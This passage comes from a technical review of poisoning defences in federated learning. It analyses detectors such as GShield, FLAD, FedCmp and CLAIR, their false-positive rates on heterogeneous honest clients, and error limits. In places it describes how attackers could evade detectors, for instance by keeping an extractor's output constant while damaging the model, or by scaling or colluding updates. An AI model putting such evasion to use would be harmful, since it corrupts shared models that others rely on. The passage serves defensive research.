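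The distance threshold is $k$ times the standard deviation of honest clients' distances, without their average added. With ten normally distributed features, honest distances average 3.1 with a standard deviation of 0.7. If $k$ is 3, the threshold is 2.1 and about 93 per cent of honest clients exceed it. The usual threshold, the average plus $k$ standard deviations, would be 5.2.

The 99.01 percent "detection accuracy" in the abstract is the finished intrusion detector's accuracy on network traffic, not the share of clients that the auditor classified correctly. It comes from a test with 20 clients, half with only harmless traffic and half with only attack traffic. The table gives the intrusion detector's accuracy in that test, in percent.

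| Attack on the training | SecureDyn-FL | FLTrust | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| Harmless traffic relabelled as malicious | 96.0 | 46.4 | 98.6 |
| Malicious traffic relabelled as harmless | 98.1 | 75.1 | 92.6 |
| Both | 96.9 | 47.0 | 83.9 |
| Scaled updates | 98.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Identical malicious updates | 99.0 | 98.6 | 46.0 |

Unlike the five alternatives in the full comparison, SecureDyn-FL kept the model accurate under every attack. But the 99.01 per cent accuracy comes from the attack with identical updates, where FLTrust was nearly as accurate. That attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time against FLTrust and 4 per cent of the time against SecureDyn-FL. SecureDyn-FL was more accurate under this attack than with no attack, so differences of half a point probably mean little.

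The direct evidence on client detection is a set of curves plotting true positives against false positives. Soomro and colleagues report that their system had the best curves, but these come from KDDCup, a different collection of network traffic from the one in their main tests. They do not state a false positive rate for the main tests. This omission matters because those tests include two very different groups of honest clients, and a mixture model could easily classify one of them as malicious.

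The abstract also includes a promise to detect "stealthy and adaptive poisoning attacks", but the threat model excludes sophisticated adaptive attacks and collusion between malicious clients. The attacks in the table follow fixed procedures, so they do not show how well the auditor would detect an attacker who adjusts to its thresholds. The attack with identical updates also seems to involve collusion, since the clients need some way to agree on what to send.

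### GShield: learning from rounds assumed clean

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) uses only honest examples, taken from an initial period of "safe rounds". It works on the last layer's gradients, where flipped labels leave the clearest traces.

1. In each safe round, the server computes the cosine similarities between clients' last-layer gradients and splits the clients into two clusters with k-means.
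2. It keeps the larger, denser cluster, averages those clients' updates and records the mean and standard deviation of their similarity scores.
3. After the last safe round, it averages these figures to get an honest mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
4. From then on, it accepts client $i$ only if $|s_i - \mu|/\sigma$ is below a threshold, where $s_i$ is the client's similarity score.

Sameera and colleagues' algorithm fits a single normal distribution to one number per client, although they call the result a Gaussian mixture model. It has no separate component for malicious clients and does not use expectation-maximization (EM). The distance in step 4 is the Mahalanobis distance for one feature.

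GShield assumes that every client is honest in the safe rounds, yet it learns from only one of the two clusters, which could make honest clients look too uniform. As a rough illustration, if honest scores follow a normal distribution and the server keeps the upper half, the standard deviation of that half is only 0.6 times the true one, and its mean is too high. A threshold of two estimated standard deviations would then reject about 36 per cent of honest clients. GShield's clustering uses all the pairwise similarities, so it may reject fewer honest clients than this, but they would still be mainly those with unusual data.

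The tests used 50 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and half of the clients took part in each round. Sameera and colleagues measured recall on the class whose labels the attackers flipped. The table shows this recall as a percentage, with five safe rounds and 25% of clients malicious. The first two datasets contain network traffic, and the others contain images.

| Dataset | GShield | FLAME | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean |
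|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 76.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 83.7 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 53.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3 | 85.0 | 80.5 | 83.5 | 88.8 |
| EMNIST digits | 97.9 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 85.7 | 85.0 |

GShield had the highest recall in all four cases, by a wide margin on network traffic, but the exact margins are less certain. On CIC-Darknet2020, the trimmed mean's recall was 15 per cent with 5 per cent of clients malicious and 76 per cent with 10 per cent malicious. More attackers should not raise recall, so the results probably vary a lot between runs. The paper's text also gives an improvement of about 412 per cent on Fashion-MNIST with 25 per cent of clients malicious, which its table does not support.

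Using more safe rounds did not reliably improve recall. With 25 per cent of clients malicious, increasing them from 5 to 15 raised recall on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 84 to 91 per cent but lowered it on EMNIST from 98 to 88 per cent.

The experiments closely matched GShield's assumptions, since the attackers joined only after the safe rounds and only flipped labels. An attacker present from the start could distort the baseline, especially if several malicious clients sent nearly identical updates and formed the denser cluster. Sameera and colleagues did not test this case, and they did not report how many honest clients GShield rejected.

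### FLAD: learning features from a small clean dataset

FLAD also learns only from honest examples, but its server computes new ones every round. Tang and colleagues gave the server 200 to 500 clean examples, depending on the task.

1. It splits its dataset into small batches and trains a separate copy of the current model on each. With 300 images and batches of 64, this gives about five examples of honest training.
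2. For each of a few selected layers, it trains a small neural network, the feature extractor, to output 1 for these honest examples.
3. It feeds each client's layers through the extractors, which reduces the client to one number per layer.
4. It groups the clients with DBSCAN, using a radius based on the spread of the extractors' outputs for the server's own examples.
5. It keeps the cluster that best matches the honest examples in direction and length, treats all other clients as malicious and averages the models that remain.

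FLAD trains its extractors without any malicious examples, so an extractor that always output 1 would fit its training data perfectly but be useless for detection. FLAD therefore relies on the extractors giving different outputs for inputs unlike their training data, even though nothing in the training requires this.

Tang and colleagues report detection rates for 50 clients, 20 per cent of them malicious, training on IID MNIST data. The rates in their table are averages over six attacks: Gaussian noise, sign flipping, updates of zero, a backdoor in the training data, a scaled backdoor and a backdoor split among clients.

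| Detector | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAD | 100% | 0.8% | 97.7% |
| FLDetector | 100% | 5.0% | 94.1% |
| FLAME | 74.3% | 69.1% | 26.5% |

FLDetector also detected every malicious client without any trusted data, so FLAD's clean dataset only helped reduce false alarms in these tests. On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, the final model's average accuracy was 64.1 per cent with FLAD, 63.5 with FLDetector and 54.4 with FLTrust, which also had a clean dataset.

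Tests with parts of FLAD removed show that the server's examples represent the clients poorly. On heterogeneous MNIST data, the full system classified every client correctly, with or without an attack. A simpler version accepted a client only if its features lay within the range suggested by the server's examples. This version wrongly rejected 10 per cent of clients when there was no attack and classified only 9 per cent correctly under sign flipping. One likely reason is that the server trains each copy on a single batch, while a client with 1,200 images goes through about 19 batches per pass. DBSCAN allows for this mismatch because clients can join the honest cluster through their neighbours.

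A version that clustered the layers directly, without the extractors, wrongly rejected 91 per cent of clients when nobody attacked. Training on the server's clean dataset alone gave a model with 72 per cent accuracy, compared with 95 per cent for FLAD, so the clients' data was still needed.

The final model's accuracy barely changed when Tang and colleagues reduced the clean dataset from 300 to 100 images or skewed it heavily towards one class. By contrast, FLTrust's test error reached 78 per cent with a similarly skewed dataset in a targeted attack on MNIST. But the server still drew its images from the same collection as the clients, and a skewed sample of MNIST differs much less from the clients' data than writing styles differ between regions. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that FLAD performs worse if the clean dataset contains poisoned data.

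Tang and colleagues tested FLAD against more varied attacks than those used to test GShield, and none resembled FLAD's labelled examples, since those were all honest. They also designed an adaptive attack in which the attacker knows the extractors. The attacker starts from an honest client's parameters and changes them in small steps until FLAD would detect the next step. Even with 70 per cent of clients malicious, the final model was about as accurate as without an attack.

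However, each step of this attack moves the extractors' outputs away from the honest ones. A more dangerous attacker would keep the outputs constant while doing as much damage to the model as possible. This should be feasible because each extractor reduces thousands of parameters to one number. The attacker could also change layers that FLAD does not examine. On CIFAR-10, FLAD examines only three layers of ResNet-18, and examining large layers would require much larger extractors. An extractor's first layer has a tenth as many neurons as inputs, so it needs 2.5 million weights to examine a layer with 5,000 parameters and would need 100 billion for one with a million.

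### Direct evidence on semi-supervised EM

There is little direct evidence on semi-supervised EM for detecting malicious clients. No published experiment seems to fit labelled and unlabelled clients together and measure how many of each group the server classifies correctly. SecureDyn-FL has the most similar components, since it collects labels and uses EM, but it does not appear to use the labels in the fit.

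FedLNS (Li and colleagues) and FLANDRE (Kamiguchi and Nishio) both use mixture models without labels. FLANDRE provides better evidence than FedLNS that EM itself can identify clients, because its tests measured this directly. EnCAgg uses known honest clients but no mixture model.

These results make semi-supervised EM plausible, but they don't show that it would beat simpler methods. A fair test would give the same features to a classifier trained only on labelled clients, a mixture model fitted without labels, and a semi-supervised mixture model. It would need rounds without an attack, attacks that differ from the labelled examples, and harder attacks than those in FLAD's detection table, where FLDetector found every malicious client without labels.

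## Honest clients that look malicious

Detectors based on norms and cos, or cosine similarity, rely on honest clients sending similar updates. When data differ widely between clients, an honest update can be far longer than the rest or point the opposite way. If its features match those of a malicious update, no classifier using those features can separate the two.

### Why honest updates differ

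Suppose 25 hospitals with equal amounts of data train a model to distinguish three diseases. Of these, 24 see only the common diseases A and B, in equal numbers, and the last sees only the rare disease C. For simplicity, the model ignores the patient's scan and has one adjustable score per disease. It already predicts each disease at its true overall frequency, which is 0.48 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.04 for C.

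The gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the label. After one step with a learning rate of 1, a hospital's update is therefore the share of each disease in its data minus the predicted share. The table also includes a hospital that sees only A, for comparison.

| Hospital's data | Update | Norm | Cosine with a typical hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B (typical) | (0.02, 0.02, −0.04) | 0.05 | 1 |
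| Only C | (−0.48, −0.48, 0.96) | 1.18 | −1 |
| Only A | (0.52, −0.48, −0.04) | 0.71 | 0.07 |

The rare-disease hospital's update is identical to one an attacker could make by reversing a typical update and multiplying it by 24. SignGuard would reject it because its norm is more than three times the median. But the 25 updates add up to zero, as they should when the predictions already match the overall frequencies. If the rare-disease hospital is excluded, the average becomes (0.02, 0.02, −0.04), and the model gradually stops predicting C.

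Clients with common classes can also send conflicting updates. If one hospital saw only class A and another only class B, their updates would have a cosine similarity of −0.99. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that Krum may then alternate between honest groups or choose a malicious update that lies between them.

The number of local steps affects an update's direction as well as its length. Suppose two clients start at (0, 0) and have the same best parameters, (1, 1). In each step, the first parameter moves half of the remaining distance to its best value, and the second moves a twentieth. A client that takes one step sends (0.50, 0.05), while one that takes 30 steps sends (1.00, 0.79). The second update is 2.5 times as long as the first, and the cosine between them is 0.84, even though both clients are moving toward the same parameters.

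Some systems deliberately lengthen honest updates. In q-fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power $q$, which gives more influence to clients on which the model performs poorly. With $q = 2$, a client with three times the usual loss multiplies its update by nine times the usual factor. *FUSE* (2026) points out that the norm alone cannot distinguish this from malicious scaling. Its defence, which uses a small trusted dataset, still rejected up to 9.7 per cent of the honest updates from high-loss clients.

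### Varying heterogeneity with a Dirichlet parameter

Researchers usually control how much clients differ through the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$. In the version that *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026) describes, they take each class in turn and draw shares $s_1, \dots, s_N$ for the $N$ clients. The shares add up to 1, and client $i$ receives the fraction $s_i$ of that class's examples. The probability density of the shares is

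$$p(s_1, \dots, s_N) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{N} s_i^{\alpha - 1}$$

If $\alpha$ is well below 1, most clients' shares of a class are close to zero and a few clients receive nearly all of it. If $\alpha$ is large, every share is close to $1/N$. With ten clients, the average share is 10 per cent, and the standard deviation of the shares is 3 percentage points when $\alpha$ is 10, 9 points when it is 1, and 21 points when it is 0.1.

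*Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) measured how far each client's model diverged from the shared one on Fashion-MNIST. All clients settled at similar levels of divergence with an $\alpha$ of 10, but some stayed well apart from the rest round after round when $\alpha$ was 0.1.

A Dirichlet split of one dataset varies how often each class occurs in each client's data, but not what the examples of a class look like. It therefore cannot reproduce the difference between two hospitals that see the same diseases but use different scanners. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) instead divides its data by the hospital it came from.

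### Measured false positive rates

Heterogeneity lowers accuracy even when the server excludes nobody. In *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (2026), accuracy under plain averaging fell by about 4.5 per cent on average when $\alpha$ was 0.5, compared with IID data, and by more at lower values of $\alpha$. Researchers therefore need the false positive rate to tell whether a detector excluded honest clients, because a less accurate final model is not evidence that it did. They rarely report this rate at several levels of heterogeneity.

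Differences between clients' data sometimes have little effect on how many honest clients are flagged. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) tested an older detector called Spectral, which compresses and reconstructs each update and flags clients with above-average reconstruction errors. It wrongly flagged 23.2 per cent of honest clients with IID data and 25 per cent with non-IID data. The threshold probably caused most of these false positives, since some clients will be above average even when all are honest.

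In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy by 21 percentage points and cut the attack's success rate by 17 points, but the detector's AUC barely changed. AUC measures only how well the detector ranks malicious clients above honest ones, so the number of honest clients above a fixed threshold may still have changed.

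Dou and colleagues give the broadest comparison of false positives, though at only one level of heterogeneity. The table shows the percentage of honest clients that each detector flagged on CIFAR-10. SafeFL-CL, their own method, tests each client's model on synthetic data and keeps the largest cluster of clients with similar losses.

| Detector | No attack | Scaled backdoor | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
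| FLAME | 43 | 20 | 18 |
| FLDetector | 35 | 0 | 13 |
| FLTrust | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 5 | 9 | 22 |
| DeepSight | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| SafeFL-CL | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The false positive rates for training under attack come from the column that Dou and colleagues label as false negatives, because they seem to have swapped the two error rates. For FLAME under the scaled backdoor, they report a false positive rate of 7 per cent, a false negative rate of 20 per cent and an accuracy of 84 per cent. With 30 per cent of clients malicious, those error rates would give an accuracy of 89 per cent, but swapping them gives 84. Swapping the rates in the other rows also makes them match the reported accuracies.

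Dou and colleagues also varied heterogeneity, but they report only detection accuracy for those tests. They write that FLDetector is less reliable when data are very heterogeneous, but its accuracy against a backdoor split among clients rose from 82 per cent with IID data to 92 per cent with the most heterogeneous data. It is also hard to explain why one version of SafeFL has a reported accuracy of 94 per cent with no attackers, since it flags every client whose loss is above the median, which is about half of them.

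### KeTS and FedCmp

Two defences from 2025 try to avoid mistaking unusual clients for malicious ones. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, compare each client only with its own previous update. Every client starts with a trust score of 1, and in each round the server subtracts

$$0.1 \times \big(1 - \cos(u_t, u_{t-1}) + \lVert u_t - u_{t-1}\rVert_2\big)$$

If the cosine is negative, the server sets the client's score to zero and never selects that client again. Otherwise, the server looks for gaps in the scores and averages the updates from the highest-scoring group. The rare-disease hospital would pass as long as its updates kept pointing in the same direction.

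With an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and no attack, KeTS reached 83.7 per cent accuracy on MNIST, against 83.8 per cent for plain averaging. Its accuracy stayed above 82 per cent under six attacks. Gangwal and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed stable when they varied $\alpha$, but they did not report false positive rates.

The trust score can only fall, which would be a problem for honest clients in longer training. An honest client whose consecutive updates have a cosine of 0.95 and lie 0.05 apart loses 0.01 per round and reaches zero after 100 rounds, but the tests lasted only 50. A single reversed update also excludes a client permanently, which puts honest clients at risk late in training, when their update directions become noisy. The tests probably did not reach that stage, since an accuracy of 84 per cent is low for MNIST and suggests that the model was still improving steadily.

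*FedCmp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the differences between honest clients as a signal. The server picks 40 parameters from a layer near the output. For each parameter, it divides the clients into two groups by value and gives a vote to everyone in one of the groups. Honest clients' values vary, so each honest client should get a vote about half the time. Malicious clients that compute their updates from a common formula tend to fall in the same group, so they collect unusually many or few votes. The server then splits the clients by their vote counts and keeps the larger group.

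On MNIST, with an $\alpha$ of 1 and 8 of 20 clients malicious, FedCmp rejected less than 1 per cent of honest updates under each of five attacks. With only one malicious client, it rejected 8.6 per cent under the Min-Max attack, probably because it always splits the clients into two groups. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that FedCmp also removes honest updates when there is no attack. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy was 85.7 per cent without an attack and between 86.0 and 87.1 per cent with one.

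The FedCmp experiments varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 10, but the paper reports only accuracy for them. On CIFAR-10, every method tested lost accuracy at $\alpha = 0.01$, so it is unclear how much of FedCmp's loss came from rejecting honest clients.

### What a flag means when attackers are rare

In the earlier example with 10 malicious clients among 1,000, most flagged clients were honest. This is still true of a better detector with a true positive rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. On average, it flags 9.5 malicious clients and 49.5 honest ones, so only about 16 per cent of flagged clients are malicious. The table shows how this percentage changes with the false positive rate.

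| False positive rate | Honest clients flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 91% |
| 1% | 10 | 49% |
| 5% | 50 | 16% |
| 25% | 248 | 4% |

With a false positive rate of 5 per cent, excluding every flagged client removes about five honest clients for each malicious one. This is worthwhile only if a malicious update does at least five times as much harm as losing an honest one. A single scaled backdoor update may well do that much harm, but a client that flips a few labels may not.

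Reducing the weight of flagged clients, rather than excluding them, does less harm to honest clients flagged by mistake. If the server halves their weight, 50 such clients keep half of their influence. Malicious clients also keep half of theirs, and an attacker can recover the rest by doubling the length of its update unless the server also clips it.

Checking clients again helps if the detector's errors are independent between rounds. If the server acts only on clients flagged in two rounds, it flags 9.0 malicious clients and 2.5 honest ones on average, which raises precision to 78 per cent. But a client with rare data still has that data in the next round. If the detector flags the same 50 honest clients each time, precision stays at about 15 per cent regardless of the number of checks. The clients that stayed apart at an $\alpha$ of 0.1 suggest this is a real risk. A second check should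 therefore use different evidence, such as the model's accuracy on the client's rare class.

Permanent exclusion after a single flag is dangerous even when errors are independent. With a false positive rate of 5 per cent, an honest client that takes part in 100 rounds has a 99.4 per cent chance of being flagged at least once.

### What wrongful exclusion costs

If the server keeps excluding the rare-disease hospital, the model loses at most 4 percentage points of overall accuracy, because only 4 per cent of patients have disease C. But those patients may never get a correct diagnosis. Gangwal and colleagues note that an excluded dataset may contain most of the examples of a class, so that no other client can make up for its loss.

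Excluding the hospital can also make it look more suspicious, because the update that could correct the model becomes more unusual as the model's estimate of C's frequency drops. If that estimate falls from 0.04 to 0.01 after the exclusion, the hospital's next update would be 99 times as long as a typical one, up from 24 times.

Some federated systems exist mainly for rare cases. *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025) trains a diagnostic model across institutions that cannot easily pool patients' photographs. A clinic with most of the known cases of one syndrome would be among the most valuable participants, but a detector might flag it as malicious because it holds those cases.

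To measure this effect, researchers need to distinguish the harm an attack does from the harm of losing the attacker's honest data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* pairs every run under attack with one without the malicious hospital. If accuracy falls equally in both, the missing data explain the drop. The study also examines which hospitals lose accuracy when the server uses robust aggregation.

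### Fed-RoSeC: correcting labels instead of discarding data

A server can also try to repair a suspicious client's data. Augello, De Paola and Lo Re (2026), in *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils*, propose this for clients that train a shared detector of harmful Android apps. Some clients label apps carelessly, while malicious ones reverse every label. MUD-HoG gives unreliable clients less weight, but this method, Fed-RoSeC, tries to make their data usable:

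1. After some initial training, the server computes a distance between every pair of clients from the length and direction of their updates.
2. It groups clients with similar distances to the others, scores each group by its average distance from outsiders and fits a three-group Gaussian mixture to the scores.
3. It decides which groups are honest from the shape of the distribution of distances, so it does not need an honest majority. It then retrains the model on those clients.
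4. Each remaining client computes the retrained model's loss on each of its own apps and fits a two-group mixture to these losses. It relabels an app with the model's prediction if the app has at least a 95 per cent probability of belonging to the high-loss group.
5. Clients whose labels now seem clean rejoin the training, and steps 3 and 4 continue with the larger set of honest clients.
6. Once no more clients change status, those still outside replace all their labels with the model's predictions. Everyone then joins a final round of training.

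Augello and colleagues call Fed-RoSeC's label correction semi-supervised, but it classifies apps, not clients. The server identifies suspicious clients in steps 1 to 3 without knowing in advance whether any client is honest or malicious, so Fed-RoSeC is not a semi-supervised client classifier.

Augello and colleagues tested Fed-RoSeC with 100 clients. In one case, about 76 per cent of all labels were wrong at the start, and Fed-RoSeC reduced this to less than 10 per cent. FedCorr, an earlier label-correction method, made the labels worse when about half were wrong, because it followed the incorrect majority. The two methods performed about equally well when few labels were wrong. A version of Fed-RoSeC that was told which clients were honest produced a more accurate model, so errors in identifying clients reduced accuracy somewhat. Augello and colleagues do not report how many honest clients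 the server isolated.

The final step assumes that malicious clients correct their labels when told to. A real attacker could report clean data, rejoin and continue the attack. The method also suits clients with careless labels better than clients with rare data. In the hospital example, the model gives disease C a probability of only 0.04, so correctly labelled cases of C have a high loss. The hospital might relabel them as A or B and erase information that only it has. The experiments varied the number of wrong labels but did not include clients with rare, correctly labelled data.

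### CLAIR: looking for what honest clients share

Clients that fine-tune a language model may have different tasks as well as different data. He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, propose a method called CLAIR for this case. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small addition to it. Client $k$ ends up with

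$$W_k = W_0 + B_k A_k$$

The matrix $A_k$ extracts a few features from the input, and $B_k$ determines how the model uses them. CLAIR assumes that honest clients extract nearly the same features, so they share a matrix $A$, but may use them differently. Subtracting one honest client's weights from another's then gives

$$W_j - W_k = (B_j - B_k)\,A$$

When the server subtracts one client's weights from another's, the original weights cancel out. If both clients are honest, the difference depends only on the shared features. If one is contaminated, the difference usually contains something else. The server estimates the shared features from all pairs of clients and removes their contribution from each difference. It keeps a client if little remains in at least half of that client's comparisons. Honest clients can therefore differ a great deal without looking suspicious, as long as they differ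 only in how they use the shared features.

He and colleagues simulated linear models in which 40 per cent of the clients were contaminated. The server found at least 99 per cent of the contaminated clients with matrices of 10 by 10 or 20 by 20, and 75 to 80 per cent with matrices of 50 by 50. Their overall accuracy figures imply that the server excluded no honest clients in eight of nine settings and about 3 per cent in the other. These false positive rates are very low, but the honest clients in the simulation had exactly the same features, as the method assumes.

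He and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Transformer to copy sequences of letters, with nine honest clients and one contaminated client that had learned a mismatched task. CLAIR identified the contaminated client both when the honest clients had the same task and when their tasks differed. When the tasks differed, the results for individual layers were less clear because the honest clients also differed from one another. The threshold was 0.5 for identical tasks and 0.01 for different ones, and the operator of a real server might not know which to choose.

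The table shows the honest clients' average accuracy in percent.

| Honest clients' tasks | Each client alone | Average of all clients | Average of honest clients only | CLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 78.3 | 62.9 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| Different | 77.8 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 77.9 |

When the tasks differed, removing the contaminated client and averaging the honest clients' weights still gave a worse result than training each client separately. Perfect detection would therefore not have solved the problem. CLAIR avoids it by giving each client its own model and averaging only the part of the weights unrelated to the shared features.

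CLAIR counts any client that needs different features as contaminated, whatever the client's intentions, so it could still exclude an honest client with a rare task. That client would keep the model it trained itself. In the test with different tasks, exclusion would have worsened its result by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, far less than the rare-disease hospital loses when a single shared model stops recognising its patients.

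## Malicious updates that look honest

A detector misses some malicious clients and flags some honest ones because the two groups' features overlap. This overlap sets a lower limit on the error rate of any classifier.

### The lowest possible error rate

Suppose a client is equally likely to be honest or malicious, and the detector flags it if its feature vector falls in some region $A$. Let $H(A)$ and $M(A)$ be the probabilities that an honest and a malicious client's features fall in that region. The detector errs when it flags an honest client or misses a malicious one, so its error rate is

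$$\tfrac12 H(A) + \tfrac12\big(1 - M(A)\big) = \tfrac12\Big(1 - \big[M(A) - H(A)\big]\Big)$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between $M(A)$ and $H(A)$ that any region can give. No detector can therefore have an error rate below

$$\frac{1 - \text{TV}}{2}$$

A detector reaches this limit if it flags exactly the clients whose features are more probable for a malicious client than for an honest one. TV ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical and the best detector does no better than random guessing, to 1, when they do not overlap and perfect detection is possible.

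For a single normally distributed feature with the same spread in both groups, the best threshold lies halfway between the two means. If the means are $s$ standard deviations apart, the lowest error rate is $\Phi(-s/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

| Distance $s$ between the means | TV | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 31% |
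| 2 | 0.68 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 7% |

These figures assume that half of the clients are malicious. If only 1 in 100 is, even the best detector at $s = 1$ makes almost as many errors as one that flags nobody. To catch half of the malicious clients at $s = 1$, the server must set its threshold at the malicious mean, which wrongly flags 16 per cent of the honest clients. At $s = 3$, a threshold at the malicious mean would wrongly flag only about 0.1 per cent of them.

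### Pooling several rounds

The server can reduce the overlap by averaging a client's feature over $T$ rounds. If the rounds are independent, averaging divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{T}$ and leaves the means unchanged, so the distance between them grows from $s$ to $s\sqrt{T}$ standard deviations. With $s = 0.5$, a single round gives an error rate of 40 per cent at best. Averaging over 16 rounds raises the distance to 2 and cuts the error rate to 16 per cent. Reaching 5 per cent would take 44 rounds.

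In practice, a client's updates are correlated across rounds because it trains on much the same data each time. Zhang and colleagues found that a client's past updates help to predict its next one, and FLDetector works only because of this. Suppose half of the variance in the feature comes from lasting differences between clients and half from noise that changes every round. Averaging over rounds reduces only the noise. With $s = 0.5$, averaging sixteen rounds then lowers the error rate from 40 to 37 per cent, and even an unlimited number of rounds would leave it at 36 per cent.

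Changes in a client's updates can help identify it as malicious even when their average does not. In *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (2023), the server sends each client a specially built gradient and examines the response. The method assumes that an honest client, even an unusual one, keeps moving the model towards a fit with its own data, while a malicious client that computes its update from other clients' updates changes direction abruptly. This should keep honest clients with rare data from being flagged, but the method, like FLDetector, is probably weak against clients that train normally on false labels.

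### What the features leave out

Norms and cosines compress an update of perhaps a million numbers into a few, so two updates with the same features can do different things. If the reference direction is (1, 0, 0), the updates (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) both have a norm of 1 and a cosine of 0.6. Suppose the second parameter helps the model recognise a rare class and the third makes it respond to a backdoor trigger. The first update is then useful and the second harmful, but the server computes the same two numbers for both. Computing features cannot increase the total variation distance, so a detector that used the complete updates would have an error limit at least as low, though it would need far more data to get near it.

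Even the complete update does not reveal intent. Suppose two hospitals with identical data label every benign tumour as malignant, one because of a spreadsheet error and the other on purpose. If they train in the same way, they send identical updates, and no function of those updates can distinguish the mistake from the attack.

Honest and malicious clients can also look alike when they are scored by their effect on the model. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes a method for finding the malicious clients after a deployed model has misclassified an input chosen by the attacker. The method scores each client by its influence on that misclassification, but some honest clients score as high as malicious ones. It therefore uses a second influence score, on which these honest clients also score high but malicious clients do not.

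Researchers disagree about how much harm an honest-looking update can do. *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* argues that the closer a malicious update is to honest ones, the less influence it has. *Privacy-Preserving and Poisoning-Robust Federated Learning for Industrial IoT* is less optimistic, because factory data are noisy and differ between sites, which leaves room for malicious updates within the normal range. Both can be right. When honest updates are nearly identical, a malicious update that resembles them can do little damage. Heterogeneous data scatter honest updates more widely, so a malicious update can lie further from the average, and do more harm, without standing out.

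### Detection late in training

Honest updates shrink as the model converges, and researchers disagree on whether this makes malicious updates easier or harder to detect. *Secure-CHG* argues that malicious updates shrink too, until distances and angles can no longer separate the two groups, and calls this "Late-stage Failure". In *DeMAC*, Yang and colleagues observe that the gap in gradient norms becomes clearer after convergence, when only malicious clients' updates still contain something new for the model to learn.

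Yang and colleagues assume that a malicious client trains on poisoned data and that the poisoning is visible in its gradient. *Secure-CHG* instead assumes that the client deliberately keeps its update to the same order of magnitude as the honest ones, which would remove the gap that DeMAC measures.

The argument also depends mostly on the malicious update being as long as an honest one, and very little on the noise shrinking. Suppose honest updates are pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters. Their squared length is then about $d\sigma^2$, and the squared distance between two of them is about $2d\sigma^2$. A malicious update of the same length is also at a squared distance of about $2d\sigma^2$ from an honest one, so a distance-based defence such as Krum cannot pick it out. This is true whether $\sigma$ is 1 or 0.001. If the malicious update is three times as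 long as an honest one, which is still the same order of magnitude, its squared distance from an honest update is about $10d\sigma^2$, or five times the squared distance between two honest updates, however small $\sigma$ is.

Relative measures do not change when all updates shrink by the same factor. Norms of 0.01 and 0.03 have the same ratio as norms of 1 and 3. A score based on the median and the MAD stays the same because its numerator and denominator shrink equally, and a cosine does not depend on length. Secure-CHG's statistical filter divides each last-layer gradient by its norm before comparing clients, so smaller gradients alone cannot make it fail. However, the direction that honest updates share does fade late in training, as described earlier, so cosines with the average become less useful.

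With heterogeneous data, honest updates may not shrink to zero. A shared model can stop changing because its clients' updates cancel out, even though each client alone would still move it a long way. In the example with 25 hospitals, the updates added up to zero, yet the rare-disease hospital's update had a norm of 1.18. Secure-CHG assumes that every client's update vanishes. Yang and colleagues make a similar assumption when they infer from this cancellation that each honest client's gradient is small.

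The experiments do not settle whether malicious updates come to look honest. In the main test of *Secure-CHG*, ten clients trained a small network on CIFAR-10, and two of them labelled dogs as cats. In a two-dimensional plot of the updates, the malicious clients were separate from the rest in round 5 but mixed in with them in round 45. Multi-Krum's protection failed after about 20 rounds, and over the next 30 the model classified 42 per cent of dogs as cats. The paper infers from this that nearly half of the malicious updates escaped detection, but 42 per cent is the share of dog images misclassified, and a few accepted updates can cause many misclassifications.

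Timing may explain part of the difference from DeMAC. In the label-flipping test, the shared model had already learned much of the false labelling by the late rounds, so the malicious clients' gradients had probably shrunk, as honest clients' gradients do when the model fits their data. In DeMAC's main tests, the attack began after the model had stabilised, when the poisoned task was still new to it.

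*Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (2021) agrees with DeMAC. It gives more weight to a client's distance from the shared model as training advances, because honest models differ widely at first and then converge, while a client that keeps disrupting training should converge more slowly. The method covers only attacks that aim to disrupt training and so lower overall accuracy.

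### Secure-CHG: adding the client's loss

Malicious clients that know which statistics a detector uses can adapt their updates to look honest by those measures. Several defences therefore examine how an update affects the model or how well it fits the client's data.

In Secure-CHG, each client sends its update, its last-layer gradient and the shared model's loss on that client's data, called hardness. Early in training, the server removes clients whose updates have a negative cosine with the average. It then compares the remaining clients' last-layer gradients, combines the result with each client's past scores and removes the lowest-scoring quarter, whether or not anyone is attacking. Finally, it applies a contribution check, which is the only check it uses once progress slows.

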